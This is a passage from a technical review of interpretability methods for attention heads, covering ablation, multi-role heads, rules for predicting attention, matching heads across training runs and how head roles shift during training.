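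Holding heads 2 and 6 back together would show whether the model can use one in place of the other. Separately, they leave shortfalls of 0.126 and 0.251, which add up to 0.38. A larger joint shortfall would normally point to redundancy, as in the interaction test described earlier, but the squared errors complicate this. If each head simply carried its own part of the response, the missing parts would add before squaring, and the joint shortfall would be about

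(√0.126 + √0.251)² = 0.73

It is therefore better to calculate the interaction from the slopes m(α). Heads 0 and 6 would make a useful comparison pair, since head 0 alone has nearly the same effect as head 2 alone. If holding back heads 2 and 6 blocks much more of the response than holding back heads 0 and 6, the early-frame heads probably share a function.

Even then, the redundancy would have to come from how the MLP and the output layer combine the two heads. Head 2 couldn't switch on as a backup when head 6 is missing, because both are in the same layer and neither can read the other's output. A joint probe on heads 2 and 6 would help here too. It should score about 0.21 if they contain the same information about velocity, and about 0.37 if they contain separate information.

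### The authors' reading on the four-claim scale

The study makes no parameter claim about timing, because these heads have no offset or decay parameter to read. Its pattern claim is that heads 6 and 7 attend more to opposite ends of the window. The maps, averaged over 200 windows, support this claim for one held-out recording.

There is good evidence that the model relies on temporal attention as a whole. With the nine-component circuit held back, the rest of the model hardly responds to changes in speed, and disabling temporal attention caused severe damage in the companion study. The evidence that the model relies on head 6 or head 7 individually is weaker. They matter more than the other heads, but holding either one back worsens the score by only about a quarter of a point, compared with more than three points for a complete lack of response.

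"Adaptive comparison across frames" is a role claim about the heads as a group, and the authors present it as an interpretation. The pattern-patching result supports "adaptive", since the attention weights change with speed in a way that affects the prediction. The study doesn't measure whether the gap between the compared frames changes as the authors propose. "Start monitor" and "end monitor" would be stronger claims about individual heads, and the evidence for them is poor, because fixed monitors should have passed on the change in speed through their values.

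The paper also states several limits. It tests one linear law in one small model, and its search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit. Its alterations rescale the speed of the whole body uniformly, so they don't show what happens when only an arm speeds up or when the motion itself changes. Using the centroid also limits what can be claimed about early and late frames. The average velocity depends only on where each marker starts and ends, but the spread of the spectrum depends on how the markers move in between. Heads that attend to the middle of the window could matter for that spread and have little effect on this score.

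## Whether the role holds on other inputs and in other training runs

The tests so far use inputs chosen by a researcher and a single trained model. To say that a head has a role, we also have to show that it performs that role on ordinary data, where it shouldn't perform unrelated ones. Whether the role holds across training runs is a separate question, because a head with one clear role in one model can have no counterpart in a retrained model.

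### A line-width head that also links the parts of years

Luger and colleagues examined how heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 behave across a broad sample of text. One early-layer head was already known to attend from each line break to an earlier one and compute the line's width using the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer.

On ordinary text, the same head also attends from the second token of a year to the first, as the model splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". It often links the pieces of long words too, for example by attending from "ability" back to "interpret".

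The two parts of a year are one step apart, but the previous line break may be a dozen or more steps back, so the head's time profile depends on the text. The head would look like a previous-token head in prose with few line breaks and like a longer-lag head in a test that used only line breaks.

Luger and colleagues found the three behaviours by looking at which tokens attend to which. But token pairs that look different to a reader can produce similar activity in the head, so they also looked for clusters in that activity. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest. To each set they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the line breaks, years and word pieces formed separate clusters along the first few directions.

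Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because PCA keeps only a few directions. Those directions may have little effect on the attention scores, so the head may behave the same way across separate clusters. It may also have several behaviours within one cluster, if they differ only in directions that PCA drops. A more direct test, which they propose but haven't run, would replace the head with three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that the three together reproduce its output.

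Even a correctly identified behaviour can have unexpected limits. Individual examples suggested that the head links the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 years would miss all 13 exceptions about a quarter of the time.

### Several jobs, or one broader job

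Heads with several jobs seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into features and examined the ten most strongly linked to each head. In about 90% of heads, the ten weren't all closely related, which suggests that these heads do at least two tasks each. The figure depends on judgements about which features are related, and the paper acknowledges that it may have missed some single-job heads. For one head, 10.2, separate ablation tests that didn't use these features confirmed that it both copies digits and helps predict encoded text at the end of web addresses.

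Sorting inputs by context doesn't always separate a head's jobs. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly promotes the next item in an ordered series, such as "Second" after "First", but also completes acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", both "Second" and "FLC" are possible continuations.

Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a head with several jobs disrupts unrelated functions at once. The damage shows that the head matters but not what it does. Removing the line-width head might hurt one task that depends on the previous token and another that depends on the previous line. A researcher might then conclude that the head has a general role, when it has at least two specific ones. Blocking only the attention between line breaks would test the line-width job separately.

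Conversely, a head studied on a narrow task can turn out to do something broader. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for picking the right answer in multiple-choice questions and found that none of the text examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. PCA showed one continuous cloud, so it didn't help determine whether the head had several roles.

Luger and colleagues looked at which features drive the head's attention. In multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and dialogue, the head attends to content that the model's features mark as relevant and copies it when the model is about to output it. Each task activates different features, but the head's key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly unrelated in the running state. For the line-width head, the same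 analysis of a year feature found only other year features nearby.

Their best guess is that answer selection is one case of a single, broader behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, because they studied only a handful of examples and haven't described the behaviour precisely enough to test it.

A description of what a head does needs testing on ordinary text. The head behind the "Ivory Coast" example did very well on purpose-written sentences about cities, but some of its examples from ordinary text don't involve places at all.

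A single head may also be too small a unit for some roles. In preliminary work reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a model to reproduce an attention layer's output from a set of features. When they restricted each feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They take this as moderate evidence that some attention behaviours are spread across heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

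### Predicting the head's attention and counting the misses

If we had a text description of a head's job, Luger and colleagues suggest, we could check it against every example in the data. In practice, this could work as follows:

1. Write the role as a rule that predicts which earlier step the head will attend to at any given step, or that it will attend to none in particular. Fix the rule before looking at the test data.
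2. Draw steps at random from the full range of data the model handles.
3. Add steps where removing the head raises the loss most, because a random sample can miss a rare but important job.
4. Compare the predicted step with the one that gets the most weight, leaving out attention sinks.
5. Count two kinds of miss separately: predicted attention that doesn't occur, and strong attention that the rule doesn't predict.

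*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used a version of step 3 to classify heads. It mean-ablated each head and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. It then checked whether the current token, the next token and the most-attended token fit a template.

In an invented example, the rule for the line-width head is "attends from each line break to the previous one", and the sample has 10,000 random steps.

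| | Head attends strongly | Head doesn't attend strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule predicts attention | 190, all to the predicted step | 10 |
| Rule predicts no attention | 410 | 9,390 |

The rule is right at 95% of line breaks and 96% of all steps. But the head attends strongly at 600 steps, and the rule accounts for only 190 of them (32%). By examining the other 410, the researcher would find the years and word pieces. The 96% is misleading because the head is inactive at most steps, so a report should give the 95% and the 32%.

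A rule with no misses in 300 cases, each from a different document, could still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

### Moving the cue to another lag

Random sampling can't separate two explanations that nearly always make the same prediction. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, faced this problem when studying how language models handle ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). In the 14-million-parameter version, head 2 of layer 3 looked like a head for resolving ambiguity because it gave an average weight of 0.76 to the word that settles the noun's meaning.

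In every test sentence, however, the disambiguating word came immediately before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". It therefore mostly attends to the previous token, although it gave more weight to the disambiguating words than to previous tokens in general. Head 1 in the same layer kept attending to "friendly".

In the version with 410 million parameters, several heads attended to the cue in its new position, and some also attended to it when it was a verb. But removing the most robust heads did only about a thirtieth as much damage as removing the two heads in the small model. The larger model has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the small one, so other heads may do the same work as the ones removed.

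We can test a short-lag role in the same way by moving the event while keeping its content, and then changing its content while keeping the lag. A short-lag event monitor should respond to both changes, whereas a previous-token head would keep attending one step back in either case.

### Matching heads between runs

Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their matrices, doesn't change what the model computes. Head numbers are therefore arbitrary, and we have to match heads between training runs by what they do.

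*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways heads in two models might correspond. The heads might perform the same function, develop at the same time, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Two heads can correspond in one of these ways and differ in the others.

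Trott tested when and where previous-token heads develop, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. At 16 checkpoints, he recorded the highest average weight that any head gave to the previous token. This maximum rose sharply around step 1,000 in all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of its variation across all the runs. The heads' positions in the model varied much more than their timing. The study measured only attention, not what the heads pass on.

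To match individual heads, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared whole attention maps:

1. Run the same prompts through two separately trained models.
2. For a head in the first model, calculate the cosine similarity between its attention map and that of each head in the same layer of the second model. Average the results over the prompts.
3. Take the highest average as the head's match score.
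4. Repeat with the other training runs and average the match scores.

In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of each small architecture and five of each version of GPT-2 small. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable. In deeper layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more than others in the same layer, so we can't dismiss them as noise. Training with weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads considerably more stable.

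A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the causal mask makes different heads look alike on short prompts. The cosine similarity between a previous-token head and a head that spreads its weight evenly is √(H_n / n) on n tokens, where H_n is the nth harmonic number. This gives 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that match scores fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but short prompts may also have concealed existing differences between heads.

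The method also allows several heads to match the same head in the other model. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early layers resemble each other, so a high score there may mean only that any head in the layer would match. Matching heads one-to-one would help, and so would comparing each score with the head's similarity to other heads in its own model. For a claim about lags, we should match heads by time profile on one set of inputs and test the matched heads on another.

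### A census of heads in video models

*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (Ha, Anik and colleagues, 2026) follows every temporal head through nine training runs, three for each of three sizes of a video-generating model. All runs used clips of 16 frames. In this model, spatial heads work within a frame, and only temporal heads carry information between frames.

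They scored each temporal head by how narrowly it focuses its attention:

concentration = 1 − (average entropy of the head's weights) / ln 16

The entropy measures how widely the weights are spread. A head scores 0 if it spreads its weight evenly over all 16 frames, 0.5 if it spreads it evenly over four, and 0.75 if it spreads it evenly over two. A head that puts all its weight on one frame scores 1 whether that frame is the current one or a distant one, so the score doesn't measure lag.

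The census counted a head as specialised if its score rose by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints and the curve passed a statistical test for a change in trend. In one run of the 760-million-parameter model, 16 of 448 heads qualified. Their average score had to rise under this rule, and it went from 0.258 to 0.488, while the average over all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110. The finding is that every run has a minority of such heads and that the overall average hides them. A range pooled over heads, such as SymbolicLight's half-lives, can also hide changes in individual heads.

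The number of specialised heads varied widely between runs. The three runs of the largest model (1.03 billion parameters) had 75, 26 and 23. Many heads were close to the threshold of 0.1, so small differences between runs changed the count considerably.

The next table shows how often the heads selected in two runs of the same model were at the same position, meaning the same block (layer) and head number. The expected overlap assumes random selection in each run from the heads in that row.

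| Model and blocks | Heads selected in run A | Heads selected in run B | Shared positions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, all blocks | 16 | 23 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 760M, first block | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 1.03B, all blocks | 75 | 26 | 9 | 3.32 |
| 1.03B, first block | 10 | 12 | 6 | 5.7 |

Over the whole model, the overlap between the heads selected in the two runs is well above chance, mainly because many of them are in the first block, which has only 16 or 21 heads. Within that block, the overlap is about what random selection would give. Training reliably produces specialised heads in the first block, but which of the block's heads specialise appears to be arbitrary.

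Ha and colleagues also classified the final attention maps of 34 specialised heads from the two 760-million-parameter runs. In 20 of them, each frame attended mainly to itself, and in 13 it attended mainly to a neighbouring frame. One head remained diffuse. Both patterns appeared in both runs, but the head at a given position could behave differently from one run to the other. Head 15 in the first block put 0.548 of its weight on the next frame in one run and 0.428 on the previous frame in the other. Both runs therefore have a previous-frame head, but head 15 has that role in only one of them.

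None of the 34 heads specialised in distant frames. The census therefore provides some evidence that short-lag heads are a recurring type, but no evidence that long-lag heads are, at least in this model.

Ha and colleagues removed ten of the specialised heads and measured how badly consecutive frames fit together. The error was 0.0257, compared with 0.0285 for the intact model and 0.0254 after removing ten random heads. This error falls whenever a video contains less motion, and both removals reduced motion, so we can't tell from this test whether the model relies on the specialised heads.

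### Heads that change jobs during training

A head's role can also change within a single training run. In the small Pythia model, Rivière and Trott disabled head 1 or head 2 of layer 3 at successive checkpoints by setting its query and key matrices to zero, which makes the head attend evenly. Disabling head 1 hurt the model's handling of ambiguous nouns earlier in training, while disabling head 2 hurt it later, a shift they call "passing the baton". A study of only the final model would miss head 1's earlier importance.

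They also measured attention in nine other training runs of this model at all 154 checkpoints. In every run, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that gave that word the most weight was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the others.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 heads of the language model OLMo-7B as it learned facts such as the capital of Canada. At 40 checkpoints and in the final model, they traced which heads contributed to each predicted token. They called a head "general" if it contributed to more than 10% of all tokens in the test sentences. They gave narrower labels to heads that passed this threshold only for subjects and answers, for answers to one type of question, or for the answer to a single fact.

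The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, and heads often switched labels. The group of single-fact heads changed most. Its overlap between the last of the 40 checkpoints and the final model was only 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical groups). The final model has 99 single-fact heads, and two groups of that size with an overlap of 0.2 would share 33 heads.

This turnover is less dramatic than it sounds because the comparison spans more than two-thirds of training, from the last of the 40 checkpoints at 838 billion tokens to the final model at 2.7 trillion. A head can also enter or leave the single-fact group when its contribution to one answer changes only slightly, such as from 9% to 11%. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overall trends hold for other reasonable thresholds. They didn't remove any heads to test whether the model relied on them.

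### How many runs and checkpoints a claim needs

A single run and its final checkpoint are enough for a claim about one head in one finished model. A claim about training, such as "Models like this develop a long-lag monitor", needs several runs. Even if all n runs contain such a head, the share of runs that would contain one could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. Several runs are also needed to notice that training has more than one common outcome. If a head is equally likely to develop in either of two layers, the probability that it develops in the same layer in all n runs is 2 × 0.5^n.

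| Number of runs | 3 | 5 | 9 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest plausible share of runs with the head, if all the tested runs have it | 37% | 55% | 72% | 94% |
| Chance of missing an even split between two layers | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | Almost 0 |

Three training runs can show that a kind of head recurs, but they are too few to show that it is typical. A reasonable minimum for that is nine or ten runs that differ in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. Few researchers can retrain a large language model even three times, so most claims about a head's role in such a model should name the model and version.

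We should repeat the ablation or event test in each training run, along with the attention measurement, and report the share of runs in which some head passes. If a head with the right time profile appears in nine runs but removing it hurts performance on distant-event questions in only four of them, the role is not stable across runs, even though the attention pattern is.

We need several checkpoints spread over the last part of training to show that a head's role has settled, and at least a few during the change itself to date when the role appeared. In Pythia, the main changes came after 2 to 4 billion tokens, but the first OLMo checkpoint in Hakimi's study came after 20 billion, so the study would have missed a similar early change in OLMo. Early checkpoints alone aren't enough either, because some heads in the 760-million-parameter video models began to specialise around step 2,000 and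 others after step 60,000. Ha and colleagues required at least 20 checkpoints for their main analyses, which is a sensible minimum if the checkpoints cover the whole of training and are closer together near the start.
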